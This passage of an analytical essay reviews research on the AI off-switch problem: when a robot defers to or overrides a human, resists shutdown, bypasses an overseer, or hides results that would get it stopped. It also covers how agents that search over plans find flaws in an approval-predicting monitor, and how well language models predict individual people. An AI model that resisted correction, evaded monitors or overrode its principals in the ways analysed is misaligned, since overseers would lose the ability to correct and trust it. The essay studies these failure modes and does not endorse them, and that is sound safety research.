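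A simple case shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a teacher repeatedly chooses between two kinds of lesson, one of which is always better, and each time has an independent 20% chance of picking the wrong one. A robot with no initial view that follows the majority of her first three orders will choose wrongly only 10.4% of the time. It disobeys her third order in 16% of cases, and is right to do so in four out of five of them.

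This robot treats orders as evidence instead of commands. As it learns more, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the human. It therefore defers less and less to a fallible human, even though it still aims to serve her.

The robot's advantage over blind obedience depends on having the right list of things the human might care about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked some of these features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. The missing features are like the attributes a proxy leaves out, except that here they are missing from the robot's model of the human.

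Suppose a tutoring system has three lesson plans, which change test scores by −1, 0 and +1. Its model assumes that the teacher cares only about test scores, but leaves open how much she cares and whether she wants them higher or lower. She orders the middle plan because it leaves time for stories. If she wants higher scores, the third plan is best, and if she wants lower scores, the first is. The middle plan is never better than both of the others under this model, so the system can explain her order only as a mistake. It will therefore be inclined to override her when its model leaves out something she cares about.

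Milli and colleagues propose a way to check whether a robot's model of human preferences is missing features. A robot that infers the preferences that make a human's orders most likely should almost always agree with her first order, because it has no other evidence. In their experiment, the robot obeyed the first ten orders while testing whether a model fitted to each order alone would have agreed with it. If the model disagreed too often, the robot treated its model as missing features and kept obeying. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were. But the check can reveal only features that affect the human's orders. For example, if a teacher cannot see that her pupils are losing their curiosity, her orders will not reflect it and the check will not detect that the feature is missing.

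Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### A robot that doubts the answer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth challenges three premises of the off-switch game. A robot might not maximise expected utility. It might be unsure whether it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. The human's answer might not reveal her real preferences.

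Denying the last of these weakens the argument most. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only slightly more. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The general threshold gives the same figure, since the expected loss is 0.5, the expected gain is 40.5, and 0.5/(0.5 + 40.5) is about 1.2%.

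Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If a robot is confident enough in its own judgment, any chance of such errors is enough to make it refuse to be switched off.

Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then decide for itself. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.7, while hearing the answer and then deciding is worth 40. Deciding is worth more because Rob would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 after a "no", so it would book the hotel anyway. Below the threshold in the general formula, a "no" convinces the robot that the action is bad. Above it, the robot would go ahead despite a "no", so it prefers not to give the human control.

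One reply is that a robot should not defer to someone who is probably wrong. Neth accepts that ignoring the human can be rational from the robot's point of view, but whether it is good for the human depends on the robot's prior, meaning its beliefs before the human answers. Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, but the robot is 99% sure that it is worth +10. With that prior, the robot defers only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time, so if the human errs 5% of the time, it acts. Acting loses 2 on average, while deferring would have gained 5.3. Designers made the robot uncertain because they could not write down the true utility, and Neth objects that the right prior may be just as hard to write down.

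His other two doubts concern how robots handle information. First, an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer not to receive evidence that could mislead it. Second, exact conditionalisation is too demanding for computers in complex cases, and an agent that knows it might update incorrectly can have reason to refuse free information.

These doubts matter most if the robot hears the answer and then decides what to do. If the switch works mechanically, the robot's later reasoning has no effect. If the human is infallible, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, so any decision rule that permits an option that is never worse than the others will permit deferring, even if the rule doesn't maximise expected utility.

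Risk aversion can make a robot either more or less willing to defer to a fallible human. Neth mentions risk-weighted expected utility. In one version of this rule, the agent squares its probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, which makes good outcomes count for less. In the first example, with a 0.6 chance of +10, the highest error rate at which the robot still defers falls from 43% to about 16%. Above that rate it switches itself off, which is at least safe. With a 0.9 chance of +10, the limit rises from 18% to about 21%, because acting alone now looks riskier too.

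Neth objects to the claim that a robot is guaranteed to defer, and his objection succeeds. A robot might still defer in most cases, but he points out that one failure could be irreversible and that misleading signals about preferences are common. He cites Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot confident enough in such a plan might carry it out without asking anyone.

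### Learning what people want from their choices

Designers might get a better prior by having the robot learn it from people's choices. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds this step. The human first sends the robot a record of her choices between pairs of options. The robot fits a model of her utility to the record, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. Her choices may be noisy, or she may be unable to tell similar options apart.

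If Alice is rational, the original result still holds, because deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If her choices are noisy, the robot can have a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about her utility. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of her utility, while versions that kept a range of possibilities sometimes did. They advise against building such robots on models that give only a single estimate. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee that a robot will defer, however, since Rob is unsure of Alice's preferences and makes the booking anyway.

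Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg and colleagues for representing a fallible human as someone who sometimes minimises her own utility. That representation is psychologically odd, but it does not affect the arithmetic, because choosing the worse of two options by mistake has the same result as choosing it on purpose. Their stronger criticism is that the robot in the earlier model never learns anything about the human's preferences.

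Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens if communication carries a penalty. A robot that is certain of the human's utility will then never defer, even to a rational human, because it would incur the penalty without learning anything. Uncertain robots may stop asking too. In the hotel example with an infallible Alice, Rob books without consulting her if the penalty is above 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues recommend that people who want to keep control should not penalise messages. But interruptions take up people's time, and a robot that served true utility would have to take this into account.

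Finally, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops the assumption that a person can always rank two options. Alice might care about both quiet and a central location without a fixed rate for trading one against the other. If Rob, her robot, asks her to choose between a quiet hotel and a central one, she might pick the first today and the second tomorrow. The paper shows that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a robot that assumes a single utility function. If Rob treats her changing answers as errors, it may conclude that her choices are no better than random and stop deferring to her. The paper notes that the usual way of collecting feedback on language models has this flaw, because it makes people pick one of two answers.

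One proposed remedy is to let people say that they cannot rank the options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. These functions never all rank acting above deferring to a rational human. They may not all rank deferring above acting either, so the robot may have no decisive reason to choose one over the other. On this account, deferring is always permissible but not always required.

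### Wanting what the human wants

Every version of the game assumes that the robot's payoff is the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to optimise a human's utility is a difficult open problem. If training instead produces a robot that is certain of a proxy, it has no reason under the theorem to accept shutdown.

Researchers disagree about which kind of agent tends to result from training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents with settled goals are the default. It also describes the opposing view of AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that corrigibility can correct its own errors. If he is right, training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown might lead to stable corrigibility. The paper acknowledges that no result yet settles the question.

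Even a robot with the right objective might bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as an important limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn U from that source and then decide whether to act. In the first example, a robot that could learn U exactly, without losing any utility, would expect to gain 6. It would expect the same gain from deferring to an infallible human, but only 6 − 14e from deferring to one who sometimes makes mistakes.

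## Whether an AI could know human utility as well as people do

A robot in the off-switch game would have less reason to ask the human about an action if it could already tell how good the action was by her standards. Whether an AI could do this depends on what counts as knowing a person's utility.

### Four kinds of access

"Access to utility" can mean any of these:

- predicting what a person will choose
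- judging whether a particular change is better or worse by her lights
- possessing her whole utility function, which ranks every possible state of the world
- being moved by her utility, in the sense of choosing actions by how well they serve it

An AI might predict what a person will choose, know what would be good for her, or act to promote her good, and it can do some of these without the others. An online shop's software might predict that a customer will order crisps at midnight without having any information about whether she will be glad she did. Her sister might know that she would be happier without the crisps but not know whether she will order them. The robot in the off-switch game is designed to maximise the human's utility even though it doesn't know what that utility is.

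An overseer with an off switch mainly needs judgement, because she can recognise harm without having a complete utility function. If an AI could judge changes as reliably as people do, it would therefore match them in the way that matters most for the information problem.

Such an AI could still do harm. Suppose that a tutoring system has to choose one of three plans for the term, and its proxy is the test score:

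| Plan | Change in test score | Change in true utility | Teacher's verdict if she saw the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills all day | +6 | −5 | Stop |
| Drills and stories | +4 | +2 | Continue |
| Stories and experiments | +2 | +5 | Continue |

The system might predict all three verdicts correctly, know that stories and experiments are best for the pupils, and store the whole column of true utilities. It would still choose drills all day, because it ranks the plans by test score. Its knowledge could even make things worse, because if it expects the teacher to stop it once she sees the results, it has a reason to hide them from her.

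People, too, can know what others value without being motivated to act on it. A salesman may know which customers will regret their purchases and sell to them anyway. Evidence that an AI understands what people value is therefore not evidence that it acts on that understanding.

### Why an AI might learn what an overseer knows

Suppose a teacher walks into a classroom, senses that the pupils have lost interest and switches the tutoring system off. Something in the room caused her judgement, and her judgement caused her to press the switch. Whatever allows an overseer to recognise harm must therefore show in her behaviour, her speech or at least her brain activity. An AI with enough records of these could in principle learn which scenes lead to which judgements.

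Nobody can look directly into another person's mind, so people have to learn her values from much the same evidence an AI would use. An AI might have far more of that evidence, from millions of people.

This argument doesn't settle how much data the AI would need. It also covers only the judgements people actually make. If an overseer sees only test scores, an AI that learns from her will learn to approve of high test scores.

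Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, argues that some of the most important judgements are easy to predict. He considers an agent that chooses actions by predicting how its overseer would answer "how happy would you be if I did *a*?" Such an agent doesn't need an accurate model of her preferences to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. If it is considering an action because the action would manipulate her, it should easily predict that she would object.

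Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors, has suggested that this looks easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replies that it is easier to tell whether a described plan misleads someone than to invent a plan that does, so an agent that can do the second should be able to do the first. He also expects predictions to improve as agents become more capable, so weaker systems should give people plenty of evidence about those predictions.

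All of Christiano's examples are objections to how the agent treats its overseer. Most people object to being deceived, so an agent can predict this without knowing much about any one of them. Objections to the results of its work depend more on the individual. In the example of happiness and beauty, the right moment to stop depended on how much people valued beauty. Christiano's argument therefore helps more with the incentive problem than with the information problem.

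### One behaviour, opposite preferences

An AI that learns from behaviour has to work out both what people want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

Suppose that Tom walks past a gym on his way home every evening and never goes in. Here are three explanations:

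| Explanation | Value of exercise | Value of rest | How Tom chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants rest | −1 | +1 | He picks the better option |
| He wants exercise | +1 | −1 | He picks the worse option |
| He wants neither | 0 | 0 | He goes home whatever the values are |

All three fit Tom's behaviour perfectly, so watching him for another year would not show which is right. A milder version of the second is common. Tom may be too tired every evening to do what he would prefer on reflection.

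Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between what someone wants and what he does his "planner". They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour, as in the third explanation.

An AI that tries to help Tom cannot avoid the problem by compromising. If it takes him to the gym when he wants rest, or home when he wants exercise, he loses 2 compared with the better option. If it tosses a coin, he loses 1 on average whichever he wants, which is half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an AI does, there is some reward function for which it falls short by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

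Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Since a planner and a reward function together determine behaviour, no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The third explanation comes close to this limit, because it consists of little more than a record of what Tom does. Putting a minus sign on both the reward function and the planner also turns any explanation into its opposite, so the two are almost equally simple.

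They conjecture that an explanation people would accept as reasonable is likely to be more complicated, since it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest.

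None of this makes Tom's behaviour harder to predict, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI can predict it perfectly. But even perfect prediction would not give the AI a judgement about whether Tom is better off, which an overseer needs.

Asking Tom doesn't avoid the theorem either, because his answers are also behaviour. He might say he wishes he exercised more because he means it, or because he thinks he ought to say so. A brain scan might reveal more about how he reaches decisions, but someone would still have to decide which processes in his brain were preferences and which were biases.

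### Assumptions that people share

The theorem applies to people as much as to an AI, yet people regularly judge each other's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

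Even a weak assumption about how people choose can be enough to show which option someone prefers. Suppose that Tom goes home on 73% of evenings and to the gym on the rest. In the model of human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, he goes home with probability 1/(1 + e^(−kd)), where d is how much more he values rest than exercise and k measures how reliably he picks what he values more. For a probability of 73%, k times d must be about 1, so d could be 1 with k at 1, or −1 with k at −1. If we assume that people tend to choose what they want, k is positive, so Tom must prefer rest. This doesn't show how much he prefers it, because if k were 2, d would be only 0.5.

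A wrong assumption can do more damage than making no assumption. If someone wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every day, an AI using the same model infers that they want to smoke, and it becomes more confident with every further cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the model fails in this way when people depart from rationality systematically rather than at random.

They propose using people's assessments of each other's irrationality. Conversations and novels are full of remarks such as "he only agreed because he was tired", and language models learn from such text. A designer would have to assume that these remarks are evidence of what people really want, since no observation can show that they are. But people rely on a similar assumption, and it makes a large body of evidence usable. The theorem rules out learning values without any assumptions, but it does not show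 that an AI must know less than people, because designers could build in the assumptions that people make.

### What unlimited data leaves open

Even if an AI knows exactly how people's choices depend on their preferences, several reward functions may fit all their choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which differences between these functions remain undetectable with unlimited data. Some are harmless, such as doubling every reward.

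Even a correct ranking of options can leave out information an AI needs to choose between them. Suppose a teacher correctly ranks lessons A, B and C in that order. Her values for them could be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. A tutoring system has to choose between B and a new lesson that is equally likely to turn out like A or like C, and so is worth 5 on average. It should choose B if the first set of values is right and the new lesson if the second is.

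A teacher who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who makes none. If she is more likely to choose wrongly when two lessons are close in value, how often she does so shows how close they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of this kind, an AI could recover the rewards for everything that can happen in its environment. But they stress that the result depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes and on having unlimited data.

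The uncertainty can become more serious when an agent applies what it has learned in a different environment. Suppose an AI infers a teacher's values by watching which lessons she chooses. One lesson leaves half the pupils working alone and half in groups, and the AI can infer from her choices only that this lesson is worth 0 on average. She might value working alone at +5 and working in groups at −5, or the other way round. In a new school, the same lesson leads 90% of pupils to work in groups. The lesson is then worth −4 if the first pair of values is right and +4 if the second is.

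Skalse and colleagues prove that, after such a change, data of this kind may put no limit on the learned value of the actions whose results have changed. Their theorem requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. It covers what an AI can learn from watching how someone acts, but the AI could settle this case by asking the teacher to compare the two outcomes. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining sources can reduce the ambiguity when each source leaves different things uncertain, and they suggest gathering data from several environments. Most kinds of data are enough to choose the best actions in a single unchanging environment.

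However, an agent that optimises a proxy changes its environment. It may create situations that nobody had in mind when they gave their earlier judgements, and that is when an overseer most needs to know whether to stop it.

### How well people know their own values

The arguments so far rely on the assumption that a person has a definite preference for the AI to discover. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people do not have reliable access to their own values. The order of questions can change how people assess their values. In a study of choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

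People may also not yet have the preferences an AI is trying to learn. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines an ageing billionaire who wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. He asks his valet to teach him. The valet could focus on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or steer him towards health or animals. All of these approaches fit the billionaire's present values, but they could lead him to very different choices, each of which he would sincerely regard as his own. If he forms his preference while choosing, even complete knowledge of his mind beforehand would not reveal which charity he prefers.

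This is a problem for the billionaire as well as for an AI, since he can't find an answer by introspection if there isn't one. He may have authority over the answer rather than knowledge of it, because his choice can settle what he prefers, whereas a prediction by his valet or an AI can't.

An AI might also help create the preferences it predicts. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai describes an honest AI whose understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased. It offers to explain why its user should adopt some new value, and presents the arguments so clearly that they are very convincing. The AI answers her questions truthfully, but she still ends up with the wrong value.

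It is then unclear whether the AI should follow the values she had before the conversation or those she has now. Christiano, in the same discussion, chooses her present values and wants the AI to influence them only in the way she wants. Wei Dai objects that the AI can then change the values it is supposed to follow, and that a user may have little idea how she wants her values to change. The AI might then predict her approval perfectly, partly because it had caused it.

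### How well language models predict individuals

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems can predict particular people. Many of their experiments use "digital twins", language models that receive a large amount of information about someone and answer questions as that person would.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on their personality, abilities, economic preferences and decisions. They gave a language model part of each person's answers and had it predict the rest, which came from 16 experiments on judgement and a pricing study. They scored each prediction by how close it came to the person's answer, with 100% for an exact match. The model's predictions scored 71.7% on average, against 59.2% for random guesses. When the participants answered the same questions again a few weeks later, their new answers scored 81.7%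 against their earlier ones.

The twins scored about 88% as high as the participants themselves, but random guessing would account for much of that score. The twins covered 12.5 of the 22.5 points between random guessing and the participants' consistency, or about 56% of the gap.

Some of the twins' errors were systematic. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but has a 5% chance of causing death. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Someone who refuses may be making a mistake, or may think it worse to cause a death than to let one happen. The data on choices does not show which, so an AI that assumed a mistake and gave her the vaccine might be overriding her preference.

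Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They invited people from the same sample to take part in 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with those of their twins on 164 outcomes. The results were:

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
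|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers from the person | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy measures how close the twins' answers are to people's real answers, while correlation measures how well the twins distinguish one person from another. Twins given 500 of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than twins given 14 facts such as age, income and political party. The extra answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers were also closer to the language model's own answers than to those of the people they represented. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they found was 0.23.

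The best results so far come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised to use Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and repeated these tasks two weeks later. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interviews or with each other, then measured how often the model chose the same answer as the participant on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

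| Method of prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with both, trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

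With the interview and surveys, Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between picking the most common answer and matching the participant's answers as well as she matched her own, and the specially trained model closed almost four-fifths. Unlike Peng and colleagues' twins, Claude's simulations resembled the people they represented more than they resembled a generic person.

But this success did not extend to decisions about money. In five economic games, Claude's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the interview and surveys, and 0.27 with only demographic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while the participants' own error after two weeks was 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

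The two studies' results may differ partly because Park and colleagues' test questions were closer to the information the model already had about each person. Their surveys and most of their test questions asked about attitudes, while Peng and colleagues tested twins on new topics and experimental set-ups. An overseer's hardest decisions also concern new situations, so Peng and colleagues' results may be the better guide to them.

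Accurate predictions about a group can also hide poor predictions about its members. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling predictions among the participants would leave every average unchanged while removing all information about who gave which answer. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Toubia and colleagues' data and found that digital twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer information about each person improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the amount of human data researchers needed.

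A system can reduce its errors by leaving the hard cases to people. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a digital twin answered survey questions for a person only when its confidence exceeded 75%. It answered 51.1% of the questions and passed the rest to the person. Its answers differed from the person's by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That error might be acceptable in a survey, but one point could easily separate an overseer who would let an agent continue from one who would stop it.

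An AI could predict a person's answers better than her own earlier answers do. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 89% of the time. Her answers on two separate days will agree about 80% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right 89% of the time.

To match a human overseer, an AI often does not need to know a person as well as she knows herself. Officials at a ministry that oversees a tutoring system have to judge what is good for pupils and parents, and they may understand these people less well than a model that has interviewed them for two hours. But these experiments mostly test whether a model can predict what people will say or choose. Predicting a parent's opinions about schools is some evidence that a model could judge whether a change to a school is better by her standards, but testing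 the model on changes she has lived through would provide stronger evidence.

### When a predicted objection becomes a proxy

An AI that could predict an overseer's objections would not necessarily solve the information problem, because its predictions would come from a model that is itself a proxy. Designers could train a model to predict when the overseer would want to stop the agent, and have the agent avoid any plan with a predicted objection. But an agent that searches for plans that pass this test may find some that pass by mistake, just as Gao and colleagues' language models found answers that a reward model scored too highly. Christiano sets this problem aside when he argues that objections are easy to predict, and notes that it affects any approach to corrigibility that uses machine learning.

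The severity of the problem depends partly on what the system does after the model flags a plan. Suppose a tutoring system can devise 100 harmful plans, all of which would raise test scores more than any harmless plan. The model flags each harmful plan 99% of the time, with independent errors. If the system proposes its highest-scoring plan and shuts down when the model flags it, a harmful plan gets through 1% of the time. If the system instead moves on to its next plan after each flag, it ends up with a harmful one unless the model catches all 100. The chance of harm is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and with 1,000 harmful plans it rises to almost 100%.

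So the same model can be a fairly good alarm and a poor filter. More searching would matter less if the errors had a common cause, so that the model missed either all the harmful plans or none. It would also matter less if few harmful plans scored better than the best harmless one.

The size of the largest errors matters too. Suppose the model estimates how much the overseer would approve of each plan, and is never off by more than 1 point for any plan the agent could carry out. The plan with the highest estimate is then at most 2 points worse than the best plan, however hard the agent searches. In that case, optimising against the model is safe enough for most purposes.

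A model with a low average error can still lead an agent to choose a bad plan. Suppose that true values range from −10 to 10, and that the model is exactly right about every plan except one in a million, which it overrates by 100 points. The model would pass almost any test. An agent that compares 1,000 randomly chosen plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering an overrated plan. An agent that compares ten million is almost certain to encounter at least one, and will then choose an overrated plan even if its true value is −10.

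A reader commenting on Christiano's essay suggests that an agent should rank outcomes by a pessimistic estimate instead of its best guess, and be more pessimistic the more outcomes it compares. If the errors in its estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest among 1,000 outcomes is typically about 3.2, and among a million about 4.9, so a modest margin would be enough. But the reader warns that errors in models of people's utility are probably extreme more often than they would be under a bell curve.

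Deferring to a person when the model is unsure helps less once an agent starts to search for plans, because it may find those about which the model is confident but wrong. Christiano considers adversarial training the most plausible remedy. Designers look for cases the model gets wrong, correct its answers and train it again. This can reduce the number of errors, but designers can correct only the ones they find and recognise.

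An agent that optimised for a live overseer's approval could also find plans that fooled her, so her judgement can become a proxy. But she can investigate a suspicious plan, change her mind when she sees its effects, and refuse to look at more plans. The agent also cannot test a million plans on her in an afternoon, as it could on a model of her. Even if the model made mistakes no more often than she did, the agent would have far more chances to find the model's mistakes.

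## What remains of deference when the AI knows as much as the human

The robot in the off-switch game defers because the human may know something about true utility that it doesn't. An AI that could judge outcomes by her standards as well as she can would lose that reason to defer. This is a problem for designers who rely on a robot's uncertainty, because an AI that wrongly believes it can judge that well also loses the reason, and it is the AI that people most need to stop.

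A robot's reason to defer to a human weakens quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If an action could gain 10 or lose 20, a robot that is 99% sure the action is good will defer only if the human errs in less than about 2% of decisions. At 99.99%, the limit is about 0.02%, or one mistake in 5,000 decisions. The limit approaches zero as the robot approaches certainty, even if that certainty is mistaken.

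### An agent that has learned all it expects to learn

A robot might start out uncertain and become confident later. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI argue that this problem, which they call the problem of fully updated deference, undermines the whole approach. The Arbital entry *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers three possible utility functions equally likely. It starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers heading for the off switch. If it believes that they know the right function and will pursue it reasonably well, it can conclude that the first function is wrong and assign a probability of 50% to each of the other two.

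Suppose that the AI can achieve 100 by pursuing the right function, that this achieves nothing by the other function, and that people would achieve 60 on their own. Its options are then:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep pursuing the first function | 0 |
| Pick one of the other two | 50 |
| Divide its efforts evenly between them | 50 |
| Shut down and leave the work to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, then pursue it | 100, minus the cost of finding out |

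Without the last option, finding out later which possibility is right, the AI would shut down even if people were much less competent, as long as many possibilities remained. With ten, a guess would be worth only 10. But the last option is worth the same however many possibilities remain, and in this example the AI prefers it to shutdown if finding out reduces the option's value by less than 40. Expecting to learn later is enough to make the AI resist now, before it has learned anything.

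If designers made the AI believe that it could not learn the right function by watching people, they would undermine its reason to shut down. The AI had that reason only because it believed that people would pursue the right function, in which case their behaviour would reveal it. If the AI decides that nothing can resolve its remaining doubts, it will maximise the average of the functions it still considers possible. It then has no more reason to defer than if it had been certain of that average from the start.

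People might not mind losing control to an AI that had learned their true utility, but Arbital warns that every starting belief anyone knows how to write down would probably lead the AI to a different one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to stop it, it asks them what colour they like. They say red, so it makes red paperclips. Its initial beliefs left only the colour open, so it has nothing more to learn from people.

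### A single wrong sign

An ordinary programming mistake can have the same effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies small games based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model in which a robot serves a human while learning from her behaviour what she wants. In one game, the AI chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a number, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows θ, and she recommends an action. In 10% of cases, however, the AI's reward function contains a sign error, so it sees the risky action differently:

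| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty AI values it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything goes perfectly in the other 95%, the average is −1.05.

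Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and a faulty AI calculates that this is never the best choice, so the AI can interpret the order only as a mistake. If designers hard-code the AI to obey the order, the human can recommend the safe action and then shut the AI down if it takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a sound AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the AI can avoid situations where the order works, a faulty one will do so, and the human again faces an expected loss.

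The size of the loss depends on Carey's invented numbers. With the same payoffs but a fault rate below about 6%, the first game would have a positive value. He argues more broadly that the theorems favouring uncertain robots assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given the evidence. He notes that a faulty prior can cause the same trouble as a sign error.

Carey also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' check, in which an AI obeys for a while and tests whether its model can predict the human's orders. Suppose the AI's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The human always chooses the good one, the model always predicts her choice, and the AI passes the check. When the AI starts to decide for itself, it takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will ignore every later order to shut down.

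### When human and AI see different facts

An AI can have reason to bypass a human even if neither makes a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a rational human and an AI receive the same payoff but different observations about the state of the world. That state determines how good the proposed action is. After receiving its observation, the AI acts, switches itself off or waits for the human to decide. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

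In their main example, a computer user wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has a program that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0:

| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **She has 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
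| **She has 2.0** | −1 (the program fails safely) | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the user should refuse when her computer runs version 1.0, where running the program is worth −1 on average, and approve when it runs version 2.0, where the average is 2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. The expected payoff rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the program for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the program for 2.0. The AI then bypasses the user half the time, because she would otherwise block the 1.0 program when her computer runs version 1.0, where it works.

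If the AI could tell the human which program it had, she could run it in exactly the two cases where it works, for an expected payoff of 2. She could get the same payoff by telling the AI her version and letting it decide. Sharing the facts removes the need to bypass her, but it doesn't settle who should have the final say.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observation adds nothing to what the AI already knows about the state, the AI can play optimally without ever waiting for the human. If the AI's observation adds nothing to what the human knows, it can play optimally by always waiting. Both results apply when the two see exactly the same facts, so a rational AI is then indifferent between deferring and acting alone. A small penalty for asking, or a small chance that the human will make a mistake, is enough to make it act alone.

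Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In another version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely programs:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| **She has 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **She has 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **She has 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

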